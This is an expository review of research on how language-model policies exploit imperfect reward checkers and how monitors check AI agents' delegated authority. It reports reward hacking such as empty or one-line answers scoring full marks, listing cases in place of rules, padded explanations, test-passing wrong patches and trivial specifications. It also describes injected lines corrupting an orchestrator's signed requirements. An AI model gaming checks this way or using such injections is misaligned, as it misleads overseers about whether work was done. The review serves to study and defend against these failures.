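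In one run, the reward was a reward model's score for the last step of a solution, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3–4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the team reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The original policy had earned 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, but the trained policy's solutions earned only 0.472 after rewording, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Earlier tests on fixed solutions had found that rewording hardly affected the scores from this family of reward models, so they did not reveal the style preference that training then exploited.

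In the other run, the reward was the lowest score of any step. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The reward model failed in training even though it had resisted the team's direct attempts to inflate its scores.

That sentence gets a full score because it contains no wrong step. Any checker that tests only whether each link is valid has the same weakness, since a chain with almost no links gives it nothing to reject. The checker must also test whether the chain begins and ends in the right place. A proof kernel does this automatically by comparing what a proof establishes with the stated theorem. A release checker would have to require all four documents.

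These runs were a harsh test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it was rarely rewarded for correct reasoning. DeepSeek trained a strong proof writer with a learned judge, but it used a second model to check the judge's criticisms and kept retraining the judge on the writer's latest proofs.

### What 58 studies show

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies finds the same broad pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can trigger cause learning to stall or collapse. The error rate matters mainly when comparing errors of the same type.

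An intermediate type of checker error is tied to particular questions, and the policy can't trigger it at will. Wrong reference answers are an example. In one study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

Whether a policy finds an exploitable error depends partly on chance. In another study, five of ten otherwise identical training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

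Programs that match answers tend to reject right ones, and judges that write out their reasoning tend to accept wrong ones. But according to the review, it isn't safe to assume the same of all programs and judges. For example, one reward model accepted only 2% of incorrect answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Error rates can also change as the model being checked improves. One judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That comparison used fixed models, so it is only indirect evidence of what might happen during training.

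The evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results depend on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge. No study trained a policy against a checker that evaluates long tasks performed by AI agents, so the findings may not carry over to delegations or software releases.

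The heavy use of Qwen is a particular concern because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when researchers rewarded it at random. *J* was zero, so the policy should have learned nothing, but its score on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the benchmark, since it could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when shown the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could do this for about 4%. Alternatively, a detail of the training algorithm may have strengthened habits the model already had. Either way, a rising score for this model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a checker works.

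### When accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) offers a theory of when exploitable errors spread. It assumes a fixed checker that accepts every valid output, and it treats training as a smooth, continuous process. Outputs then fall into three groups: valid ones, invalid ones that the checker accepts, and rejected ones. Let *q* be the share of accepted outputs that are invalid.

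For each group, there is a direction in which the model's parameters would move to make that group more likely (the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). Call these directions *g* for valid outputs, *h* for accepted errors and *n* for rejected outputs. The share *q* grows exactly when

(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*|*h* − *g*|² > 0.

The product on the left is positive if learning to prefer valid outputs over rejected ones also makes the policy prefer accepted errors over valid outputs. The other term is never negative and grows with *q* as long as the directions stay the same, so the spread of accepted errors can reinforce itself.

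In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three outputs, each with its own adjustable score: a valid release, a release with a stale approval that the checker misses, and a release that the checker rejects. Training then increases the stale share of accepted releases only if that share is already above one half. If it starts at 40%, training gradually replaces the stale releases with valid ones, whereas if it starts at 60%, the stale releases replace the valid ones.

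Real models use the same parameters for many outputs, so the threshold can be much lower. In one of the paper's simulations, accepted errors started at a 30% share and spread. Correctness improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. With a starting share of 10%, correctness and reward both kept improving.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the records of a training run alone. The checker gives the same reward to a valid output and an accepted error, so the records would be the same if every accepted output were valid. The result doesn't apply to someone who reads the outputs and knows what a valid one looks like. Such a person would have noticed the meaningless text in Huang's experiment, but might miss a subtle error in a long proof.

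They therefore add audits, in which someone determines whether each output in a sample of accepted outputs is valid. Training uses the results to make accepted errors less likely without changing how fast overall acceptance grows. In one test, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% were correct, and when a quarter of them were audited, 95.2% were correct.

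The researchers had made the error easy to find, through the hints and by teaching the model some wrong answers of this kind beforehand. Their audits were also always right. In a long proof, an auditor might miss the same faulty step as the checker and label the proof valid.

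## What if a program checks only part of the condition?

A program that applies its rules perfectly can still accept invalid outputs if the rules cover only part of the condition, as happened with the stale approval and the misstated theorems. The program makes the same error every time such a case arises, and the experiments with trigger words suggest that policies learn to exploit consistent errors most easily. The harm varied widely across studies of logic puzzles, access rules and code. Some policies learned to exploit the gap on most problems, while in one careful experiment the gap did no measurable damage.

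### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists facts about some trains, such as the colour of every car, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the model's rule to the labelled trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. It doesn't compare the rule with a stored answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

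Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is westbound. The answer "train0 is eastbound" gets both labels right, but it contains no rule, so it can't classify a third train. GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle this way, by listing ten eastbound trains. GPT-5 once wrote a list as a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, each identified by name.

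To detect such answers, the researchers copy the puzzle, giving every train and car a new name but keeping its colour and other properties. They test the model's original answer on the copy. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it mentions train0 and the copy has no train of that name. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original but fails on the copy.

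Among the 250 hardest of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano took a shortcut on 184 and found a real rule for 3%. GPT-5 took four shortcuts in the whole set. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort, so some of the extra computation went into finding shortcuts. Eight models that had apparently not been through reinforcement learning with automatic checkers took none, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Of the three OLMo models that had it, two took none and the third, which had trained for longer, took 13.

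A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renaming test. They scored each copy with both checks, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained on the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original checker kept rising while its score on the renaming test stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained on the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero.

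That evidence comes from one run per checker, on one kind of puzzle. The renaming test is also only a partial check. A policy could list the eastbound trains by description instead of by name, as in "a train with a short red car and a long blue one, or a train with three green cars, or …". Such a list would pass the renaming test as long as no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, so the gap between the two scores would not reveal it. Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such lists.

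### Reasons for an access decision

To measure precisely how much harm a partial check does, researchers need a task that also has a complete check for comparison. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the decision for every one.

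The policy receives a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program identifies the features the explanation cites. The exact score depends on whether those features determined the decision.

A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. For example, a simplified system might have three features (destination, credentials and role) and one rule, which blocks messages that contain credentials and go to a public address. If an intern sends credentials to a public address, the destination and the credentials are together sufficient, because the rule blocks the message whatever the sender's role. Neither is sufficient alone, so the pair is a minimal sufficient reason. All three features together are also sufficient,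 but not minimal, because the role makes no difference.

A decision can have several minimal sufficient reasons. If an employee's message contains no credentials and goes to an internal address, either fact alone is enough to allow it.

The exact score combines two quantities. Precision *P* is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall *R* is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason gives the highest share. Apart from penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision, the score is

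*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For the intern's message, an explanation that cites the destination and the credentials scores 1. An explanation that cites all three features has *P* = 2/3 and *R* = 1, so it scores 0.8. A checker that tests only sufficiency gives both explanations full marks.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score, and again with each of seven kinds of degraded checker. They computed the exact score of every explanation in all of these runs. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on sets of rules left out of training. The table shows its exact score on those rules after training, with two numbers where the team ran the training twice. The middle column shows how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations in a test without training, where 0.5 is chance level.

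| Checker used in training | Wrong preferences | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Tests only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Tests only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Tests only recall | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
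| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Using the exact score as the reward raised the average to 0.871, but using the sufficiency test made the policy worse. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy learned to cite more features. After the first of the two runs, its explanations averaged 0.940 on the sufficiency test, but their exact score had fallen to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received 1.00 on the sufficiency test and an exact score of 0.55. The explanations had become slightly shorter during training, so a monitor that used length to detect padding would have missed the change.

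The checker that tested only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, because the prompt already contained the decision and the explanations repeated it correctly. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the outputs in a group earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing.

Leaving a rule out of the checker did little harm. In one set of eight rules, removing the most influential one changed the decision for 10.1% of all possible requests. But a checker with a missing rule still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly, and this kind of training depends mainly on how outputs compare with others in their group. The same omission would matter far more in a monitor, which has to get each decision right.

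The language model did no measurable harm either, but it only read the explanation and listed the features cited. A program then computed the score from that list. The result is encouraging for using a model to translate prose into fields, but it comes from a single run and provides little evidence about a model that judges the reasons by itself.

Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the work with different software and a second base model. The sufficiency test lowered the exact score in all ten comparisons with an exact-score run, and in seven the drop was more than twice its standard error. But the drops were only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the team could not explain why they were smaller. No policy had more than about four billion parameters, and the training results all concern explanations of access decisions.

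The team also tested the trained models on real public access rules. The model that had learned to over-cite kept doing so, yet it had the highest average exact score of the six models, at 0.779, though the differences were within the noise. Citing nearly every feature lowers the score only slightly when most features matter, and the formula gives full credit for recall. So even an exactly computed score depends on how much its designer chose to penalize irrelevant reasons.

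### Programs that pass their tests

A test suite is always a partial check because it runs a program on only a few of its many possible inputs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how much wrong code real suites accept. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests for the fixes. Rajan asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch that passed alongside the project's own fix to see whether they behaved differently.

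Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Both models had seen the beginning of the correct fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. A patch can differ from the official fix and still be acceptable. When only differences on inputs that the bug report describes were counted, the rate for Sonnet 5.5 with the beginning of the fix visible was 21.8%.

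Tests can still have gaps after careful repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing faulty tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2, but Rajan still found hacks for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one hack, a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments rejected only the two that appeared in the tests.

These patches came from models that were trying to cheat. Rajan also examined patches that agents wrote while doing ordinary work. Other researchers had used these to train a coding model because they passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of them, and language-model reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a service that issues access tokens. No person confirmed these judgements, and the share would be somewhat higher based on a second model's review.

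Rewarding wrong code doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and a second version on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times and fixed the main analysis in advance.

Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But the policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the decrease. This agrees with the *J* formula, because the original tests still accepted valid programs more often than invalid ones.

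Zhang's policies don't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow, even in later 800-step runs with two other models. On the task with the most persistent leak, no two of the 55 confirmed wrong programs were the same.

The train puzzles may have turned out differently because their trick applies more widely. Listing the cases works on every puzzle, so success on one makes the same approach more likely on the next, whereas an incorrect program that happens to pass three tests for one task earns no reward on another. If this explanation is right, a release checker that never compares versions is the more dangerous kind of partial check, because a stale approval would pass for every product. Zhang's models were also small and the tasks short, and a stronger policy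 might find a general trick, such as recognizing the test inputs.

### Proofs of weak specifications

A program verifier avoids the sampling problem by proving that a program meets its formal specification for every input. But if the specification is weak, the verifier can still reward the wrong program. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model's average reward on held-out tasks, including partial credit for programs that only compiled, rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

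Tan then read some of the successful programs. One task was a packing problem, but its specification required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program always returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. Another task asked for the area of a farm, and its specification defined a helper function that already calculated the answer. The model just called that function. Tan inspected the outputs for only five tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 58.1% came from shortcuts like these.

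To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how faithful each specification was, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. This cut a broader collection from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. On the filtered tasks, the reward peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end of training. A later system verified programs for 31.1% of the held-out tasks, but it used a 30-billion-parameter model that could make four attempts with feedback from the verifier, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

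A policy can also weaken a good specification if the checker lets it edit the file. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, addressed this by comparing the specification in every submission with the original. They also search for statements that tell the verifier to assume something instead of proving it. The score for a submission is

*s* = Ω − *A* − 3*B* + 2*C*.

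Here Ω is the weighted share of the required facts that the verifier could prove, between 0 and 1. *A* is 1 if the submission changes the specification, *B* is 1 if it assumes something it should prove, and *C* is 1 if it does neither and the verifier accepts the whole program. Each is otherwise 0. An honest partial proof therefore scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one between 2 and 3. A program that verifies only because the policy changed the specification scores at most 0, and one with a forbidden assumption scores at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, which is better than making a forbidden assumption but worse than an honest failure.

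The list of required facts also stays fixed during an attempt. Otherwise the policy could earn partial credit by adding trivial facts and proving them.

With this reward, the policy wrote verified programs for 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%. On SWE-Proof, a set based on real software issues, it did so for 100% of tasks, up from 56.3%. But the programs verified in SWE-Proof are separate models of the behaviour each issue requires, not the projects' actual code. When the agent also had to submit a patch for the real project, its patches passed the project's hidden tests for only 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6%. A valid proof about the model doesn't establish that the patch behaves as the model does, just as the proof in a software release is useless if it covers a different program from the one in the build record.

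Freezing a specification prevents the policy from changing it but doesn't make it stronger. *SpecRL* (2026) aims for stronger specifications by training models to write them, with a reward that uses tests to measure completeness.

### Testing a checker before training

A developer can find many of these gaps before training by running the checker on outputs known to be wrong. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this by fuzzing, or generating many altered inputs to look for failures. Ray runs a checker and a stricter version on the same outputs and examines every case that only the original checker accepts.

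In one experiment, a checker that only looked for the required fields accepted 87% of 500 incorrect requests to use a software tool. Also checking the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and then checking the values in the fields reduced it to 37%. Adding tests for extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text reduced it to zero. Ray built both the faulty checkers and the incorrect requests, so the experiment shows how to locate a missing test, but its rates don't measure how common such gaps are in practice.

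The same method revealed a weakness in a real answer checker, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 valid outputs, but it could read fewer formats, so it might reject valid answers elsewhere. Another tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 of the wrong requests it received because it had failed to read any of them. A test set therefore needs to include valid outputs too.

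Comparing a checker with a stricter version can't reveal an error that both make, and the stricter version may itself be wrong. Zhang found that only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were faulty. The others mostly failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs or differences in convention. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known hacks, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Rajan could check 61 of a language-model judge's predictions that a test would block a hack, and only 31 were correct, so the judge was no substitute for running the tests. Each new test should therefore be run on a correct program, which it must accept, and on the wrong program it is meant to catch.

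A small sample from the untrained policy can show where a checker will give undeserved rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards in training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of those rewards. The sample did not predict whether the undeserved rewards would harm the policy.

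Arunkumar and colleagues' wrong-preference rate comes closer to predicting harm. In their original experiments, at the same rate of wrong preferences, checkers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. The exact ratio is uncertain, but scoring too high also did more damage when they repeated the experiments. They recommend choosing the stricter checker when a developer must accept some error.

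Another method starts from a correct output and damages it in known ways. Rajan applied this to the programs that grade 40 scientific tasks, using changes such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows and replacing values with "not a number". Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. An AI agent had also tried to fool the graders, spending up to an hour on each task. It finished its attempts on four of these five graders and fooled none of them, so the two methods find different faults.

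The method suits chained conditions because a developer can break one link at a time. For the software release, the developer starts from a valid set of documents and makes seven bad copies, each failing exactly one of the seven tests. One copy has an expired delegation, another has an approval for the previous version, and another has a correct proof about a different program. The developer should also try leaving out each document in turn. If a checker accepts any of these copies, it lacks a test, and the developer can tell from the copy which test is missing.

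This finds only the faults that the developer thought to include, and training may lead the policy to other faults. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

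## How can a monitor check delegated authority and instructions?

Before an AI agent makes a payment or changes a record, a monitor may have to establish that someone with authority allowed it. Programs have long checked chains of delegated authority, for example whenever a browser connects to a secure website. The same methods work for AI agents if each grant of authority is recorded in exact fields. But the fields may not match what the user wanted, and a program that only compares signed fields can't detect the mismatch.

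### How a program validates a chain of certificates

A certificate is a signed record that links a name, such as a website's address, to a public key. Anyone can use the public key to check signatures that the holder made with the matching private key. A browser trusts a short list of certificate authorities, which issue certificates and can let others issue them on their behalf. A website's certificate is therefore often the last in a chain of certificates.

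Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the standard procedure for checking such a chain, known as RFC 5280. The program starts with the name and public key of an authority it trusts. At each certificate, it checks that:

1. the signature is valid under the public key from the previous certificate;
2. the current time falls within the validity period;
3. nobody has revoked the certificate;
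4. the issuer's name matches the holder of the previous certificate;
5. the new holder's name is one that the earlier certificates allow.

If another certificate follows, the program also checks that the holder had the right to issue it. A field in the holder's certificate must mark the holder as an authority. If the certificate restricts how the key may be used, the permitted uses must include signing certificates. The program also tracks how many further delegations the chain allows. This number must be above zero, and the program then lowers it by one, or further if the certificate sets a stricter limit. The program rejects the whole chain if any check fails.

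These rules let authority shrink along the chain but never grow. Suppose one certificate limits later names to those under example.com, and the next limits them to those under foo.example.com. From then on, only names under foo.example.com are allowed. If the second limit were example.net instead, no name would satisfy both limits.

Here is a chain of three certificates, in which Root is an authority that the browser trusts:

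| Certificate | Issuer | Holder | May the holder issue certificates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Harbour | Yes |
| 2 | Harbour | shop.example | No |
| 3 | shop.example | bank.example | No |

Certificate 1 passes every check, so the program takes Harbour's name and key from it to check certificate 2. Certificate 2 has a valid signature from Harbour, current dates and the right issuer name. Because a third certificate follows, the program also checks whether shop.example is allowed to issue certificates. It isn't, so the program rejects the chain without examining certificate 3.

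Certificate 3 would have passed the basic tests because its signature is genuine, its dates are current, and its issuer name matches the holder of certificate 2. A program that ran only these tests would let the owner of shop.example impersonate a bank. As with the stale approval, the fault is in the relationship between two links.

The chain would also fail if certificate 2 did mark shop.example as an authority but certificate 1 allowed Harbour to create no further authorities. Some real software has missed this case. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) tested programs that should all apply the same rules, using more than 8 million certificates recombined from parts of 243,246 real ones. It found 208 kinds of disagreement between the programs and traced them to 15 causes. One program,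 MatrixSSL, ignored the limit on further delegations, and three others ignored the restrictions on what a key is for.

### Signed grants and payment mandates for agents

Designs for AI agents use similar chains, but with narrower grants. *AgentCap* lets an agent pass on only part of its authority. The agent first proposes an action, and a policy engine checks the proposal against the developer's access rules. If it passes, the engine issues a token for that action, tied to one resource, purpose, agent and session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. When a second agent acts under a delegation from the first, a gateway traces the chain back to the original token before forwarding the request. The rules can also depend on where a value came from. For example, they can allow a payment to a recipient the user named but refuse one to a recipient that appeared only in a document the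 agent had read.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proves a guarantee for a related design. Under its assumptions, whenever the system lets an agent act, some human has permission for that action, a valid chain of delegations runs from that human to the agent, and the agent is working within a scope that covers the object. The theorem doesn't establish that the action is related to what the human asked for.

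*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the transitive delegation problem, in which an action taken after several delegations can have valid credentials but no real connection to the original authorization. For example, an agent asked only to summarize some files should not inherit permission to edit them. Narrowing the permissions granted at each step prevents this if someone can express "summarize" as a set of permissions. There is still no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for a program to check and clearly enough for a user to understand.

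The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives the user two ways to authorize a purchase. A user who is present can review the final basket and sign a mandate for it. A user who will be away can sign an open mandate, which contains the agent's public key and limits on the purchase. The agent chooses a purchase within those limits and signs a closed mandate for it. The merchant receives both mandates, checks the signatures and tests the purchase against each limit. The closed mandate also contains a hash of the basket the merchant offered, so the agent can't reuse the mandate for a different basket. AP2 requires deterministic code to do all of this checking, even if the merchant uses a language model to communicate.

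Suppose a user asks for a refundable ticket to Rome for under $300, and the agent drafts an open mandate with the price limit but no refund condition. If the user signs it without noticing the omission, a non-refundable ticket for $280 passes every check. AP2 requires a trusted program, with no language model in it, to show the user the mandate before they sign. But the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, or how one shopping agent delegates to another.

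*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) cites an analysis of AP2 in which text in product descriptions steered shopping agents towards purchases the user hadn't intended, even though every signature was valid. The paper also tests how much a signature adds and where the remaining errors come from.

### *Signed but Not Safe*

In the experiment, each request passes through four AI agents. An orchestrator reads the user's request and writes instructions for two workers, each of which proposes part of the answer. A merger then combines the proposals into a final decision. A requirement can disappear or change at any of these steps.

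One request involves three settings: an administrator grant, a security review and remote access for a supplier. Granting administrator rights requires a security review, and a review rules out remote access for the supplier. The team would also like to grant both the rights and the remote access where these requirements allow. An agent that loses the second requirement may violate it by turning on all three settings.

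The researchers' design protects requirements in five steps:

1. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and translates it into a rule in a small logical language, such as "if the review is 1, then remote access is 0".
2. Code removes any item whose quotation is not in the request or whose rule it can't read.
3. Code signs the list with a key that no model ever sees.
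4. Before the workers start, code checks the signature and stops the process if the list has changed.
5. Code tests the merger's decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets one more try, and if that also fails, the system takes no action.

Chen and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of passing on requirements. They wrote 48 artificial requests for which a program could check whether a decision was correct, and fixed their main hypotheses in advance. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played every agent role. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the system acted on a decision that broke at least one requirement.

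| How the requirements travelled | No attack | Requirement altered between agents | Misleading message to a worker | Misleading message to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured text, no check | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Structured text, language-model checker | 18.8 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6 | 0 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
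| Perfect signed list, checked by code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three kinds of attack, the average rate of unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with unchecked structured text to 9.0% with the signed list. When someone altered a requirement between agents, the improvement came from the signature, because without it the code enforced the altered rule. For the other two kinds of attack, signing made no difference, and the improvement came from checking the decision.

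In the signed-list runs, a language model also checked each decision using the same list, and the team recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Under the two attacks that used misleading messages, 61 of the merger's first decisions broke a requirement. The code caught 78.7% of them and the language model caught 59.0%. The language model's false alarm rate was also 43 percentage points higher than the code's, though this was measured on only 28 correct decisions. The team didn't test a stronger model or a different prompt for this task, and either might narrow the gap.

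The code missed 13 of the 61 bad decisions because the orchestrator's list was wrong or incomplete. When the researchers supplied a perfect list instead, no unsafe decisions remained in any condition. The quotations on the orchestrator's lists were usually genuine, but it often treated preferences as requirements, as it did for 54 of the 139 items in the runs without an attack.

### What the signed list cost

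The system improved by refusing to act rather than by making better decisions. With no attack, it refused 39.6% of requests and completed 43.8% correctly, the same share as with unchecked structured text. When someone altered a requirement between agents, it completed no requests. Refusing is the right response to a forged list, but it lets an attacker who only wants to stop the work do so by changing one character.

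The results were less favourable for two other models. With no attack, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in only 2.8% of runs with structured text, but in 11.1% with the signed list, because the code enforced requirements that the model had extracted wrongly. The model produced no usable list for 8 of the 36 requests. Across the conditions tested, correct completions fell by 28.7 percentage points. The model made only four bad decisions that could be used to compare the code with a language-model checker, which is too few for any conclusion. Google's gemma-4-12b also did slightly worse with the signed list when there was no attack. Signing still stopped every altered requirement for both models, so its protection against tampering was more consistent than the benefit of the code check.

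Chen and colleagues then attacked the process before the signature by adding a misleading line to the text the orchestrator read. Unsafe decisions with the signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In every one of these decisions, the list was already corrupted when the code signed it. The quotation check didn't help because the attacker's line was by then part of the request.

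A further set of checks before signing blocked all of these unsafe decisions. A completeness test accounted for most of the blocks. It looks for words such as "must" in the request and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover the sentences that contain them. But the checks also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 ordinary requests refused for Qwen3-8B, seven would have led to an unsafe decision and only four to a correct one. The researchers drew some of the word lists from the attacks, so an attacker who used different wording might get through.

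### Language models compared with access-rule engines

The signed-list experiment used small models. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that a larger model can reproduce an access-rule engine's decisions almost perfectly. They collected public examples written for two engines, OpenFGA and Cedar, and gave three language models the same rules, facts and requests. They counted the engines' decisions as correct, so the test measures how well a model can replace an engine when someone has already written the rules formally.

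| Model | Correct decisions | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests not approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 111 |

Qwen3.5-27B reasoned before answering, using about 2,900 tokens per decision, while Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning first, so model size may not explain all of the difference in their results. The public examples may also have been in the models' training data.

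Two of the errors involve chains. Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, but the rules don't give a document's owner access to the folder that contains it. Safeguard wrongly refused to let Diana view an expense claim she had submitted. The rules let a submitter edit a claim, and anyone who can edit a claim can view it.

One wrong approval in 448 is a low rate, but nobody was trying to fool the model. If Qwen3.5-27B makes the same mistake whenever someone owns a document in a folder, an attacker can trigger it at will. The engine doesn't make that mistake, and it decides without a language model.

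In a smaller comparison, *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave logic rules, hand-written checks and a language model the same structured facts about 20 situations in which an agent tried to use a tool. All three classified every situation correctly. This suggests that a capable model can apply clear rules to clear facts, but 20 cases are too few to show that the three methods are equally reliable.

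A monitor can also appear safer than it is if it blocks actions whenever it fails to produce a verdict. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with each decision, the model gave no usable decision for 117 to 124 of 160 requests, depending on the run. The system blocked all of those actions, including permitted ones. Forcing the output into the right format made every decision usable, but the model still allowed some forbidden actions and blocked some permitted ones.

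A language-model judge's verdict can also depend on how an instruction is worded. In *CAGE* (2026), a study of authorization for tool-using agents, three harmless rewordings of one instruction moved the verdict from one end of the judge's scale to the other.

No checker can make up for missing information about the chain. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on revocable delegations. The model made 62 of 64 decisions correctly from the full history but only 32 from a short summary. The cases formed 32 pairs with opposite correct answers but identical summaries, so any checker that always gives the same answer to the same input would have scored exactly half on the summaries. A monitor therefore needs the original grants and revocations.

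### Turning written rules into code

Many organizations have their rules only in prose, and someone has to translate them before an engine can apply them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to translate such rules once, in advance, and then let code decide on each action. In simulated customer service for an airline, the share of record-changing actions that broke the written rules fell from 66.3% without the code to 2.6% with it. In a similar test for a shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

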